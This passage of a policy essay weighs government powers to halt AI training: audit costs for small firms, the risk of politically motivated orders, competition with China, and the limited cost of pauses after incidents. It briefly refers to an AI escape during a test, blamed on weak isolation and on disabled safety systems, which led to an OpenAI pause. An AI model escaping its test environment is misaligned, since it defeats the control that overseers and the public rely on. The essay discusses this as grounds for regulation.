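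Albergotti (2025) judges in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's leaders are not faking their concern. That answers the accusation of bad faith, but sincere people can also propose rules that help their company. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that audits and embedded evaluators require legal and compliance staff whom only large firms can easily afford. Legislators could exempt small companies, as the state laws do for their heaviest duties. They could also bar licensed testers from taking money from the companies they test.

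AI Central also objects that the proposed remedies would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which it blames on weak isolation of the test and on safety systems that OpenAI had switched off. This is a good argument against relying on paperwork, but a weaker one against a hold like the FDA's, because the agency could keep the test halted until the company had repaired the isolation.

The fear of arbitrary orders is harder to dismiss. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the US testing centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that could stop any training run might favour companies it liked, or threaten a company in an unrelated dispute. Some people think closer ties with the president could give the centre more influence and money, but those ties would also make its orders look political. The danger would be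 limited by published thresholds, written reasons, a quick appeal to a court, and an expiry date after which the agency had to present new evidence or let the work resume. These safeguards would not remove the danger, since judges often defer to the government when it invokes national security.

Companies also worry about competitors. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its next one. Unlike a voluntary pause, a law would bind both companies, but it would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. Gould and Bostock's forecast implies that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 126 days, or about a third to two thirds of that lead. Amodei argues that the United States should give up some of its lead for safety but not stop development, because he does not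 want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

Halts after an incident would use up much less of the lead. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September equalled about 6% of a six-month lead, and it affected one company. Even someone who thinks a general speed limit would help China could therefore support a power to close a specific experiment after an escape. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much broader bill in September, which would ban superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules.
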